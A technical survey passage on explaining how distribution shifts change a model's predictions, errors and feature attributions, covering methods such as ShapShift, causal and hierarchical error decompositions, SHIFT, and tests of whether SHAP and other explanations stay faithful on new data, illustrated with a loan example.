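Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 shifts in US census data. They drew 50 random pairs of datasets, with each dataset covering one state in one year, and used the same pairs for five tasks, such as predicting a person's income or commuting time. Every explanation used a tree with eight leaves. The average unexplained share was below 6% for random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, and always zero for single decision trees. A few shifts had no nearly complete explanation.

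These results may be too optimistic for a deployed model. The researchers trained each model on data from both the source and the target, so it had already learned from the kind of data that was meant to be new to it. A model trained only on the source could behave less predictably on new cases, and small trees might then explain less of the change in its predictions.

For neural networks, ShapShift was also compared with two methods adapted from the transport maps of Kulinski and Inouye. One attributes the change in predictions to seven clusters of records, and the other to seven features. Both took about ten times as long as ShapShift. The median faithfulness score was 0.998 for ShapShift, 0.875 for the cluster method and 0.755 for the feature method.

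### What the faithfulness score measures

To compute ShapShift's score, the researchers take one split at a time and reweight the source records until the split's probability matches the target. They record the mean prediction after each reweighting. The score is the correlation between these means and the Shapley values of the splits.

This test favors ShapShift because it compares each Shapley value, an average over all orders in which the splits can change, with the result of changing that split first, which is already part of the average. In the loan example, reweighting by employment gives a mean of 0.64 and reweighting by income gives 0.485, and both means appear in the Shapley calculation. The same is true for a surrogate of a neural network, because the reweighting changes how much each leaf counts but not the network's mean prediction within it. The score can be low only if a split's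 effect depends strongly on which other splits have already changed. The researchers confirmed the result with a second score, but it uses the same reweighting.

The feature method had a similar advantage, because its test swaps the same feature values as its Shapley calculation. Its lower score suggests that the effects of its factors depend more on one another. The cluster method's test was harder, because it moves all the records in a cluster by the same average amount, while the method's attributions use each record's own partner in the target data. Part of the gap between 0.998 and 0.875 may therefore come from differences between the tests.

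Researchers can test attributions more independently when they create the shift themselves. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) corrupted images, restored selected parts to their original values, and checked whether the model's performance recovered as much as the attributions predicted. The census data do not allow this test, because a person in one state has no true counterpart in another.

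Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established criteria can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders, so the choice of criterion can determine which one is judged more faithful. They argue that anyone who uses such a criterion should justify the comparisons it makes.

A surrogate can also get a high score in ShapShift while using the wrong feature. Suppose a network uses an applicant's rent, but the surrogate splits on neighborhood, which is correlated with rent. Reweighting the applicants by neighborhood also changes the mix of rents, so the mean prediction moves as the surrogate suggests, even though the network ignores neighborhood. Bewley and colleagues recognize that a surrogate may use such a feature and rely on their faithfulness tests to catch it. A better test would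 change the neighborhood while keeping the rent fixed, which would leave the network's predictions unchanged.

### Whether the tree describes the shift

The tree describes only the changes that affect the model's mean prediction. Suppose most of the old applicants applied at a branch and most of the new ones apply by phone. The lender's tree doesn't use this information, so ShapShift would not report the change. A domain classifier could detect it, and *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) describes a shift by explaining a classifier of this kind. ShapShift omits irrelevant changes, but it could also omit the reason the applicants changed.

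Even for changes that affect the model's predictions, the explanation depends on the tree. In the earlier example, employment rises from 60% to 80%, half of all workers have high incomes throughout, and no unemployed applicant does. With the lender's tree, the explanation attributes the entire 0.11 rise in the mean prediction to employment and none of it to income.

A second tree could start with the income question and ask only low-income applicants whether they have a job. It would make the same prediction as the first tree for every applicant. But the share of applicants with high incomes rises from 30% to 40%, so the second explanation assigns +0.048 to income and +0.062 to employment. Both explanations are complete, so the unexplained share doesn't help choose between them. The first is simpler, because only one of its two probabilities changed, but an analyst who saw only the second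 would conclude that income had shifted independently of employment.

Forests and neural networks leave even more room for choice, because the analyst can select from many trees. Research on Rashomon sets suggests that relying on a single tree is risky. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the single best tree with rankings from the best 10,000, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The single tree reached 0.7 on only five datasets, while the best 100 trees together reached it on 17. Dividing numeric features into coarse categories can also hide many good trees and some important features, according to *ArborEnum* (2026).

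Both studies concern trees that predict labels, but the same check would work for shift explanations. An analyst could collect all the trees with a small unexplained share and report only the contributions common to all of them. For the breast cancer forest, this would show whether other trees with a small unexplained share also attribute the change to the nucleoli.

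## Explaining why the model's errors increased

Once the loans come due, the lender can measure how wrong the tree's predictions were. A common measure is squared error, also known as the Brier score. It counts repayment as 1 and default as 0, and squares the difference between the outcome and the predicted probability. For a group with prediction p and true repayment rate r, the expected error is

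$$r(1-r) + (r-p)^2$$

No prediction can remove the first part, because applicants with identical records behave differently. The second part comes from predicting the wrong repayment rate. The expected error is 0.09 for high-income workers and 0.16 for the unemployed, both before and after the shift. For low-income workers it rises from 0.24 to 0.28, because the tree still predicts that 60% of them will repay, although only 40% now do.

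The average error depends on the mix of applicants and on their repayment rates.

| | Source repayment rates | Target repayment rates |
|---|---|---|
| Source mix | 0.163 | 0.175 |
| Target mix | 0.194 | 0.218 |

The error rose by 0.055. If the lender changes the mix first, the mix accounts for 0.031 and the new repayment rates for 0.024. In the other order, the mix accounts for 0.043 and the repayment rates for 0.012. The fall in repayment affects only low-income workers, so it adds twice as much error after their share has doubled. Shapley values average the two orders and give 0.037 to the mix and 0.018 to the repayment rates.

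The result also depends on the measure of error. If the lender instead counts wrong approval decisions, with the same cutoff of 0.5, the error rate rises from 23% to 42%. The mix accounts for 10 of those 19 percentage points, or about half, compared with two thirds of the rise in squared error.

Part of the increase may be impossible to repair. If the lender corrected the prediction for low-income workers to 0.4, the error would fall from 0.218 to 0.194, and no model with the same two features could do better. The other 0.031 of the increase would remain because the new applicants are harder to predict. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) separates these two effects in a simulation by comparing a source-trained model with the best possible predictor for the target. Reweighting the source data, the usual response to covariate shift,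 would not help the lender because the tree already predicted the correct source rate for every group.

### Comparing the datasets where they overlap

Changing the mix first requires the old repayment rate of every kind of new applicant, and some kinds may have no old rate. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two relations on a shared distribution S, which favors inputs that are common in both datasets:

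$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and target. In the loan example, S contains 26.5% high-income workers, 44.1% low-income workers and 29.4% unemployed applicants. The method then splits the rise in error into three terms:

- Moving from the source mix to S at the old repayment rates adds 0.0138. This term covers familiar cases that are hard to predict and have become more common.
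- Switching to the new repayment rates within S adds 0.0176. This is the concept-shift term.
- Moving from S to the target mix at the new rates adds 0.0236. This term covers cases that were rare or absent in the source.

The first and third terms both measure covariate shift. Their sum is 0.037, which matches the Shapley value of the mix to three decimal places. The two methods are not guaranteed to agree this closely.

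S is an artificial distribution, so the analyst estimates the losses on it by reweighting real records:

1. Average the model's loss on held-out source data and on labelled target data.
2. Train a domain classifier on the inputs to estimate π(x), the probability that a record with inputs x comes from the target.
3. If the datasets are equally large, weight each source record by π(x) and each target record by 1 − π(x), and compute a weighted average loss for each dataset.
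4. Subtract to get the three terms.

This requires labels from both datasets, though it needs fewer target labels than training a new model would. The loss must also be an average over individual records.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to concept shift, with a standard error of about one point, and 2.1 points to covariate shift. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. Education plays the same role as rent does in the loan example. The method detected a change in P(Y | X) but could not identify the missing variable.

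*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) applied the same decomposition to census and traffic data. It examined 169 pairs of datasets in which a model lost more than eight points of accuracy. In 87% of the pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss.

The decomposition can also show why a fix failed. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is trained to turn source and target images into features that a domain classifier cannot tell apart. Cai and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on satellite images from different years. The ordinary model lost 7.4 points of accuracy, essentially all because the mix of features had changed. DANN reduced that part of the loss to 1.7 points, but it lost another 5.3 points because the relation between its features and the labels differed between the datasets.

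### Following a causal graph

With a single covariate-shift term, the lender can't tell whether a change in employment or income increased the model's errors. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2023) divides the change in error among the mechanisms of a causal graph. A mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. Suppose employment influences income, and both influence repayment. The three mechanisms are the employment rate, the distribution of income among people with and without jobs, and the repayment rate for each combination of employment and income.

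To estimate the error after only some mechanisms have changed, the method reweights the source records:

$$\text{error}(C) = \mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\ell \prod_{d \in C} w_d\Bigr]$$

C is the set of changed mechanisms, ℓ is a record's loss, and w_d is the probability of the record's value under mechanism d in the target, divided by its probability in the source. For a low-income worker, the employment weight is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and the income weight is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Their product is 2, which matches the doubling of this group's share. In practice, the analyst estimates each weight with two domain classifiers, one that uses the variable and its causes and one that uses only the causes.

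The method uses these estimates to compute a Shapley value for each mechanism. In the loan example, the values are 0.007 for employment, 0.030 for income and 0.018 for repayment. Lower incomes among workers therefore raised the error the most, although ShapShift found that the employment change had the larger effect on the mean prediction.

The method makes three assumptions. The analyst must know the graph and have data on every variable in it. The mechanisms must be able to change independently. Any value a variable takes in the target must also be possible in the source, given the same causes.

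The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because observational data generally aren't enough to determine which variable causes which. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which a model's error rises by the same amount. In one, the input causes the label and the input's distribution has shifted. In the other, the label causes the input and the label's distribution has shifted. The correct attribution is different in each case and can be determined only from the causal graph.

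They also tested the method with wrong graphs. In a simulation where only P(Y | X) changed, the method attributed none of the error to the inputs when given the correct graph. When the arrow was reversed, it divided the error between P(Y) and P(X | Y). Treating every variable as separate gave worse results. In a test with colored digits, they changed how often each color appeared with each label but kept each color's overall frequency the same, so an analysis of single variables could not attribute the errors to color.

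### Working without a graph

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) asks the analyst only to divide the features into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and all the others. The method switches the baseline variables to the target distribution first, then the other features given the baseline, and finally the relation between the features and the label. In the loan example, with employment as the baseline variable, it attributes 0.001 of the increase in error to employment, 0.030 to income and 0.024 to repayment. Repayment gets more than its Shapley value because the method always changes it last.

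The method then ranks the non-baseline features. Without a graph, nobody knows what a shift in one feature alone would have looked like, so the researchers construct a candidate. To build it for covariate shift, they switch the chosen features to the target distribution and leave the others related to them as before. They then check how well the candidate reproduces the change in error within each baseline group:

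$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Delta_s(W) - \Delta(W))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(W)^2\bigr]}$$

W denotes the baseline variables, Δ(W) is the change in a group's error when all the other features shift, and Δ_s(W) is the change under the candidate. Suppose the error rises by 0.10 for younger patients and falls by 0.10 for an equal number of older ones. A candidate that produces +0.08 and −0.08 scores 0.96. One that produces +0.10 for both groups scores −1, because it is wrong about the older patients. The final ranking uses Shapley values of these scores. These values measure how much of the variation between groups each feature explains, so they don't add up to the rise in error.

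A similar calculation ranks the features behind a concept shift. Both calculations come with confidence intervals. In simulations, the coverage of these intervals approached the intended 90% as the samples grew, while the coverage of intervals from simpler estimators did not.

Feng and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from covariate shift. The means of nearly all variables differed significantly between the two groups, so listing the shifted variables was of little use. Their method singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or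 past substance use. Even with 3,750 records from each group, the intervals were too wide to determine which diagnosis mattered more.

### Finding the groups with the largest changes

A drop of two points in overall accuracy could mean a drop of 20 points for a tenth of the patients. Liu and colleagues look for such groups with a decision tree:

1. Weight both datasets to resemble the shared distribution of Cai and colleagues.
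2. Train one model on the source labels and another on the target labels.
3. For each record, compute the absolute difference between the two models' predictions.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree to these differences, and report the leaves where they are largest.

In the loan example, the two models would predict 0.6 and 0.4 for low-income workers and agree about everyone else, so the tree would return "employed, low income". The tree is an inherently interpretable model of the concept shift, regardless of what kind of model made the loan decisions.

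However, a change in the labels does not always raise the error. If repayment among low-income workers had risen from 0.6 to 0.8, the two models would still differ by 0.2, but the lender's squared error for this group would have fallen from 0.24 to 0.20. Chance can also make the estimated rates differ. If a group's true rate is 0.5 in both datasets and each contains only 25 members of the group, the two estimates will differ by about 0.11 on average.

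Liu and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico than in California, and concept shift accounted for 89% of the difference. The tree identified college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Repeating the analysis with neural networks identified a similar group.

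SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, adds statistical tests. Before its two stages begin, the analyst chooses the smallest group size and the smallest rise in error that matter.

The first stage tests whether error has risen by more than a set tolerance in any sufficiently large group, with separate tests for covariate and concept shift. It uses part of the data to find a likely group and the rest to test it, so a group that looked bad only by chance should not be flagged. If error is measured as the share of wrong decisions and the tolerance is five percentage points, the lender's low-income workers should trigger the concept-shift test, since their error rate rose from 40% to 60%.

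If the first stage finds a group, the second stage searches for features that could explain the increase in error. It constructs candidate shifts much as Feng and colleagues do, and rejects any that leave more than the tolerated increase unexplained in some group. Each remaining candidate is a possible explanation. With little data, the test may fail to reject poor candidates, so a long list of possible explanations can be a sign of a small sample.

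Two studies show how the setup of an analysis affects which variables appear to explain a model's errors. Both trained a neural network on data from people in Nebraska to predict public health insurance coverage, then applied it to people in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues found that income contributed most to the concept shift. SHIFT compared five groups of variables and found that demographics could explain the increase in errors from both kinds of shift. Feng and colleagues could not have ranked sex, age or race first, because they used these as baseline variables, which their method does not rank.

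### Whether targeted repairs worked

A diagnosis is useful if it leads to a better repair than the lender would have tried anyway. The next table lists the repairs these researchers tested.

| Prediction task and shift | Targeted repair | Result on target data | General repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | Add education as a feature | Accuracy rose from 61% to 70% | Not tested |
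| Employment, from a sample with too many young people to the general population | Reweight the source data | Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% | Not tested |
| Death in intensive care, Midwest to South | Add older patients to the source data | Performance improved by 10.8% | Retraining on target data, alone or merged with source data, did worse |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | Add English proficiency as a feature | The accuracy drop shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points | Not tested |
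| Income, California to Puerto Rico | Add 250 target records from the group the tree found | Accuracy improved | 250 random target records helped less |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | Update the model only for the affected group, using demographics | AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.748 | Retraining for everyone reached 0.730 |
| Hospital readmission, academic to safety-net hospital | Correct one feature | Covariate shift no longer caused significant damage in any group | Not tested |

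All three comparisons favored the targeted repair, but each has a weakness. In the intensive care study, Zhang and colleagues had created part of the shift by removing older patients from the source data. Their method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age, and the repair added older patients back. The general repairs also had only 250 target records, so they might have done better with more.

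Finding the group in the Puerto Rico study required labelled target data. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 records from their target states, far more than the 250 they added. A team with that many labels could train on all of them.

For the insurance model, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (0.728 to 0.768 for the targeted update and 0.710 to 0.750 for the general one), so the targeted update's advantage may be due to chance. The general update also made predictions worse for one group, where its AUC was 0.418, compared with 0.664 for the targeted update. But the researchers picked this group because the general update had done badly there, so the comparison favors the targeted one.

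The repairs tested without a comparison are still informative. When young people were overrepresented, the largest term in the decomposition, at 5.2 points, was for cases rare in the source. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting new data in this situation, but reweighting the old data was enough. They acknowledge that the division between the two covariate terms can be arbitrary, so an analyst should probably try reweighting first, since it is cheaper.

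Adding English proficiency as a feature helped in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish, but made no significant difference when Liu and colleagues applied the California model to South Dakota, so a missing feature that explains the errors under one shift may not explain them under another.

The readmission case most resembles what the owner of a deployed model would face, because nobody had planted the fault. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the target patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. A feature that appears under both may have changed definition, and the researchers found that the two hospitals did extract this one differently. Retraining the model might have hidden the extraction difference without correcting it.

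### What can go wrong

All of these methods are unreliable when there are too few target labels. If the lender has 250 labelled target loans, an estimated error rate of 42% has a margin of about six points either way. The new repayment rates account for only 6 to 12 points of the increase, depending on the order, and dividing the increase among many features takes even more data. In a simulation with 8,000 records from each dataset, SHIFT detected a concept shift confined to one group in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for the better of two standard tests.

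Poor overlap between the datasets causes a different problem. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target. When Zhang and colleagues reweight a source sample of 1,000, ten people receive half the weight, so the result depends on how those ten happened to behave. The shared distribution of Cai and colleagues avoids such extreme weights by giving the group a share of only 3%. But if the relation between inputs and labels changes in this group, the method counts most of the resulting increase in error in the third term, as covariate shift.

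A large concept-shift term can also have several causes. People may behave differently, a variable missing from the data may have changed, or the data themselves may be faulty. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study data faults in a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. For example, if the system fails to match some users with their listening records, it enters their activity as zero.

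Suppose 10% of users are inactive and 60% of them cancel, while 10% of active users do. If the fault sets recorded activity to zero for half of the active users, the cancellation rate among users with zero recorded activity falls from 60% to 19%. A decomposition would count this as concept shift, although every user behaves as before. The right response would be to repair the lost listening records rather than collect new labels.

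Leest and colleagues show how much a wrong assumption about the cause can affect an analyst's estimate of performance before labels arrive. They measured performance with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The next table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweight the source data | Optimal transport |
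|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting assumes that the mix of users changed, while this use of optimal transport assumes that the recorded features changed and the outcomes did not. Each worked well only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, both methods were less accurate than assuming that performance had not changed. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the data pipeline directly, for example by logging which users the system failed to match. Engineers can then reproduce the fault on old labelled data and measure how much it reduces the model's performance.

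## Checking whether explanations of single predictions still hold

A lender often has to give applicants reasons for its decisions, and those reasons may come from explanations of single predictions. Such an explanation can fail in three ways after a distribution shift.

An explanation can stop matching the model when the data shift. Suppose no unemployed applicant in the source has a high income. The lender could explain its tree with a simple score that starts at 0.2, adds 0.4 for a job and adds 0.3 for a high income. This surrogate matches the tree's prediction for every source applicant. If retired people with large pensions start to apply, the surrogate predicts 0.5 for them, including 0.3 for income, but the tree ignores their income and predicts 0.2. The explanation has become unfaithful, although neither the tree nor the surrogate has changed.

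An explanation can also accurately describe a model that is now wrong, as the SHAP values for low-income workers did after repayment fell. Testing the explanation against the tree won't reveal the model's error, because the two agree. The lender needs repayment data to detect it.

Finally, an explanation can describe a model that the lender has since replaced. If the lender corrects the prediction for low-income workers to 0.4, then with the same reference applicant as before, employment contributes 0.45 instead of 0.55, and income contributes −0.25 instead of −0.15. Any explanation on file with the old values is then out of date.

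### How the reference data change an explanation

SHAP values compare a case with reference data, so they can change even if the model and the case do not. For the single-feature model f(x) = 2x, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference data. For a case with x = 4, this is 2 × (4 − the mean of x), which gives 6 if the source mean is 1 and 2 if the target mean is 3. With a mean of 5, the value would be −2, and the explanation would show x lowering the prediction instead of raising it.

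The same thing happens if the lender averages over all applicants instead of using one reference applicant. We again assume that no unemployed applicant has a high income. With the source applicants as the reference, a low-income worker's employment contributes 0.16 and their income −0.09. With the target applicants as the reference, the contributions are 0.08 and −0.06. Employment's contribution halves because fewer of the target applicants are unemployed.

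Both sets of values are correct, but they suit different purposes. An analyst who wants to know whether the model has changed should keep the reference fixed. Current applicants are the better reference for telling someone how they compare with others applying now. A monitoring system that updates its reference every month mixes changes in the model with changes in the applicants, so its explanations will drift even if the model stays the same.

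### Why tests of explanations use unfamiliar inputs

To measure how much a feature matters, most methods remove or replace it and observe how the prediction changes. Even without a shift, this creates inputs that may be unlike any the model was trained on, such as the lender's unemployed reference applicant with a high income or a film review with half its words missing. Integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks, averages the model's sensitivity along a straight line from a blank input to the real one, and most points on that line do not correspond to any text.

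Removing words from a text can change a model's prediction either because the model relied on those words or because the remaining text is strange. Distribution shift makes these causes harder to tell apart, because the original text is also unfamiliar to the model and removing any word may affect the prediction differently than before. The test result can therefore change even if the explanations are as good as they were before the shift.

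### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) ran the first systematic test of whether post-hoc explanations remain faithful on new text. They used three datasets of general reviews (SST, IMDB and Yelp) and three of Amazon product reviews. They trained the language model BERT to recognize sentiment in each dataset, then applied it without retraining to the other two in the same group, which gave 12 combinations of a model and a new dataset. They scored the importance of each word with five attribution methods.

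Two measures test such scores by deleting words. Sufficiency measures how well the highlighted words support the prediction on their own. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers without them. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full text x. R stands for the highlighted words, x∖R for the text without them and ∅ for a blank input. If the blank input lowers the probability, the normalized measures are

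$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\;p(x)-p(R))}{p(x)-p(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max(0,\;p(x)-p(x\setminus R))}{p(x)-p(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full review and 0.4 for a blank one. If the highlighted words alone give 0.8, sufficiency is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. If the rest of the review gives 0.6, comprehensiveness is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The researchers averaged each measure over explanations containing the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

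They expected the scores to fall on new data, but in many cases the scores rose. The scores of randomly chosen words often rose too. The next table shows this for the model trained on Yelp. DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a blank input. Scaled attention multiplies the model's attention to each word by how strongly that attention affects the prediction.

| Test data | Comprehensiveness, random words | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | Sufficiency, random words | Sufficiency, scaled attention |
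|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| SST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness seems to improve on both new datasets, but its margin over random words stays at 0.04. The raw score is even more misleading for scaled attention on SST, where sufficiency rises from 0.32 to 0.45 while the margin falls from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting an attribution method on new data only if it beats random scores, and the larger the margin the better.

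One possible reason random scores change is that the denominator in the formulas, p(x) − p(∅), shrinks when the model is less certain about new text. The same drop in probability then counts for more, which would raise comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency for any choice of words. The random scores fit this pattern on IMDB but not on SST, where both rose.

Explanations did not generally get worse on new data when measured by the margin. For comprehensiveness, the margin of scaled attention rose in six of the 12 combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Scaled attention was also the only method that beat random words on both measures every time. DeepLift did worse, with its margin for comprehensiveness falling in seven combinations and rising in three. In those three, it had been worse than random even on the model's own kind of data. A lender could easily blame a shift for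 a fault that the explanations already had before it.

### A different pattern after different training

A later study, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023), used the same datasets and measures, with slightly different explanation lengths. It introduced REGEX, a training method that penalizes the model for reacting strongly to small changes in the input. REGEX also masks the words that matter least and trains the model's attention to match the importance scores of integrated gradients.

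Li and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with higher scores on familiar data than on new data except for the Yelp model, but their figures are more mixed. For the SST model, DeepLift's margin over random words in sufficiency fell from 0.41 on SST to 0.21 on both IMDB and Yelp, while its margin in comprehensiveness rose from 0.30 on SST to 0.42 on IMDB and 0.37 on Yelp. Someone who computed only one of the two measures would reach the wrong overall conclusion about these explanations.

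The training method affected the scores more than the shift did. For the Yelp model, REGEX raised DeepLift's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.63 on Yelp and from 0.23 to 0.70 on IMDB, while random words stayed below 0.2. Some of this gain may not come from better explanations, because REGEX trains the model on partly masked reviews, which makes the shortened reviews in the test closer to its training data. In some cases there was no gain. For the model trained on digital music reviews, DeepLift scored 0.15 on musical instrument reviews, slightly below the 0.16 for random words.

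Other measures of explanation quality need a baseline too. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examines a model that was trained at one hospital to rate surgeons' skill. The study compares the reliability of the model's explanations for two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostate glands of different sizes. The reliability scores for the two groups were 0.54 and 0.47 at the training hospital, 0.63 and 0.63 at a second hospital, and 0.58 and 0.63 at a third.

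The higher scores at the new hospitals may not mean that the explanations are more reliable there. The score is the area under a precision–recall curve, and even random guesses score higher when positive cases are more common. The change in the gap between the groups is a more useful warning, because the gap vanished at one hospital and reversed at another. An average over all users could hide such a change.

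### Explanations of fraud alerts over time

Reviews from another website differ abruptly from the training data, but the data a deployed model receives often changes gradually. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* follows a fraud detector through four successive periods of 59,054 transactions each. The detector is an isolation forest, which uses no fraud labels. It splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The explainer, ExIFFI, assigns importance to the features used in the splits that isolate a record.

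To test each explanation, the study replaced the five most important of 376 features with their medians from the training data and measured how much the detector's score changed. The average change was 3.49% in the first period and 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%. Over the same time, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

The 9.1% drop does not necessarily mean that the explanations became less faithful. The top five features' share of total importance in the explanations also fell, from 0.18 to 0.17. If the detector uses more features to score later transactions, replacing five of them should matter less, even if every explanation is accurate.

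The study also tested whether the original detector's explanations still held after retraining. It retrained the detector on all the data up to each period, then replaced the five features that the original explanations had ranked highest. This changed the new detector's score by 2.7% to 3.0%. Replacing the top five features from the new detector's own explanations changed it by 3.6% to 4.1%, and replacing five random features changed it by only about 0.2%. The old explanations still identified important features, but they were no substitute for new ones, because replacing their features had only 72% to 77% as much effect.

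This gap did not widen from the first period to the last, which is surprising if drift caused it. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so even two forests trained on the same data would disagree somewhat. Comparing two such forests would show how much of the gap comes from drift. The results cover only one dataset, one kind of detector and one explainer.

### When explanations stay the same and errors rise

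Stable explanations can be falsely reassuring. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to several datasets and checked whether the features with the largest average SHAP values changed. One dataset was COMPAS, which contains records of US defendants, including whether they reoffended. The researchers altered age and race and applied a random forest without retraining it.

| Group | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
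|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 38% | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| Privileged | 10% | 36% | 68% | 64% |

A false positive here is a person the model wrongly predicts will reoffend. The false positive rate rose sharply in both groups, and the gap between them widened by more than six percentage points. But age was not among the five most important features by SHAP value before or after the change, so an auditor who looked only at that list would have had no reason to investigate.

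The SHAP values were not wrong, although Zafar and colleagues call their stability misleading. The forest had not changed, and SHAP values contain no information about who actually reoffends. The researchers also ranked features by their average absolute SHAP values, so a feature that used to lower predictions and now raises them could keep its place in the ranking.

As a remedy, they propose fitting a surrogate decision tree before and after the change and comparing its most important features. This surrogate was more sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. On consumer spending data, noise left the forest's AUC at 0.87, yet only two of the surrogate's top five features stayed the same. Small trees can change a lot when refitted to a different sample. The full monitoring system, which also includes a drift detector, raised an alert in all 22 test conditions. Every condition contained some drift,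 so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need tests without drift.

SHAP rankings did change under some severe shifts. On a dataset about crime in US communities, strong noise lowered the forest's AUC from 0.90 to 0.81. Only one of the original top three features stayed in the top three, and its rank changed.

### How much explanations vary without a shift

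Explanations can vary even when the distribution stays the same, so an analyst should know how much they vary before attributing a new explanation to a shift. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) split a dataset of 72 leukemia samples and 7,129 measurements of gene activity into training and test sets in three different ways. The three resulting models all classified the test samples perfectly, but their lists of the three most important genes differed substantially.

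A single run of SHAP can be far from the truth. In one simulation with 600 records and 1,000 features, only ten features carried information about the label. One run of SHAP ranked four of those ten in the top four and a fifth twelfth, but gave the feature with the strongest true effect a score of zero.

To measure this variation, Xiang and colleagues use the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new training set from the original records, with repeats allowed.
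2. Train a new model on it.
3. Compute SHAP values for the records that were not drawn, and add up the absolute values for each feature.
4. Repeat many times to get a distribution of totals for each feature.

They then rank the features by

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of its other totals and s is the standard deviation. A feature that always contributes, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, scores 50. If the standard deviation were 5, it would score 20. In the simulation, this ranking placed eight of the ten real features in the top 12. It did so with 1,000 runs and also with only ten, although with ten runs the lowest-ranked real feature fell from 85th place to 317th.

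Retraining a model on the same data can change its explanations. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier four times with different random starting values and compared the top quarter of words in its explanations. The overlap, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. At 0.33, half the words on one list are missing from the other. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.14. REGEX raised the range to between 0.41 and 0.56, but the lists still differed a lot.

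This variation matters most when a lender retrains its model. If the important features change, the new data may be the cause, but retraining on the old data might have changed them just as much. If the model stays fixed, the analyst doesn't need to refit it and should resample only the records to be explained.

### Whether explanations reveal a misleading cue

A shift often causes errors because the model relied on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Researchers have long promoted attribution maps as a way to find such cues. In one well-known case, the cue was a photographer's watermark that helped a model recognize horses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the maps depend on what the model learned.

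Researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. In the third, no training picture had a watermark. Only the networks from the first setting learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures like those they were trained on but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

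The maps highlighted the watermark in all three settings. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, but the watermark's usefulness as a cue in training explained at most 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

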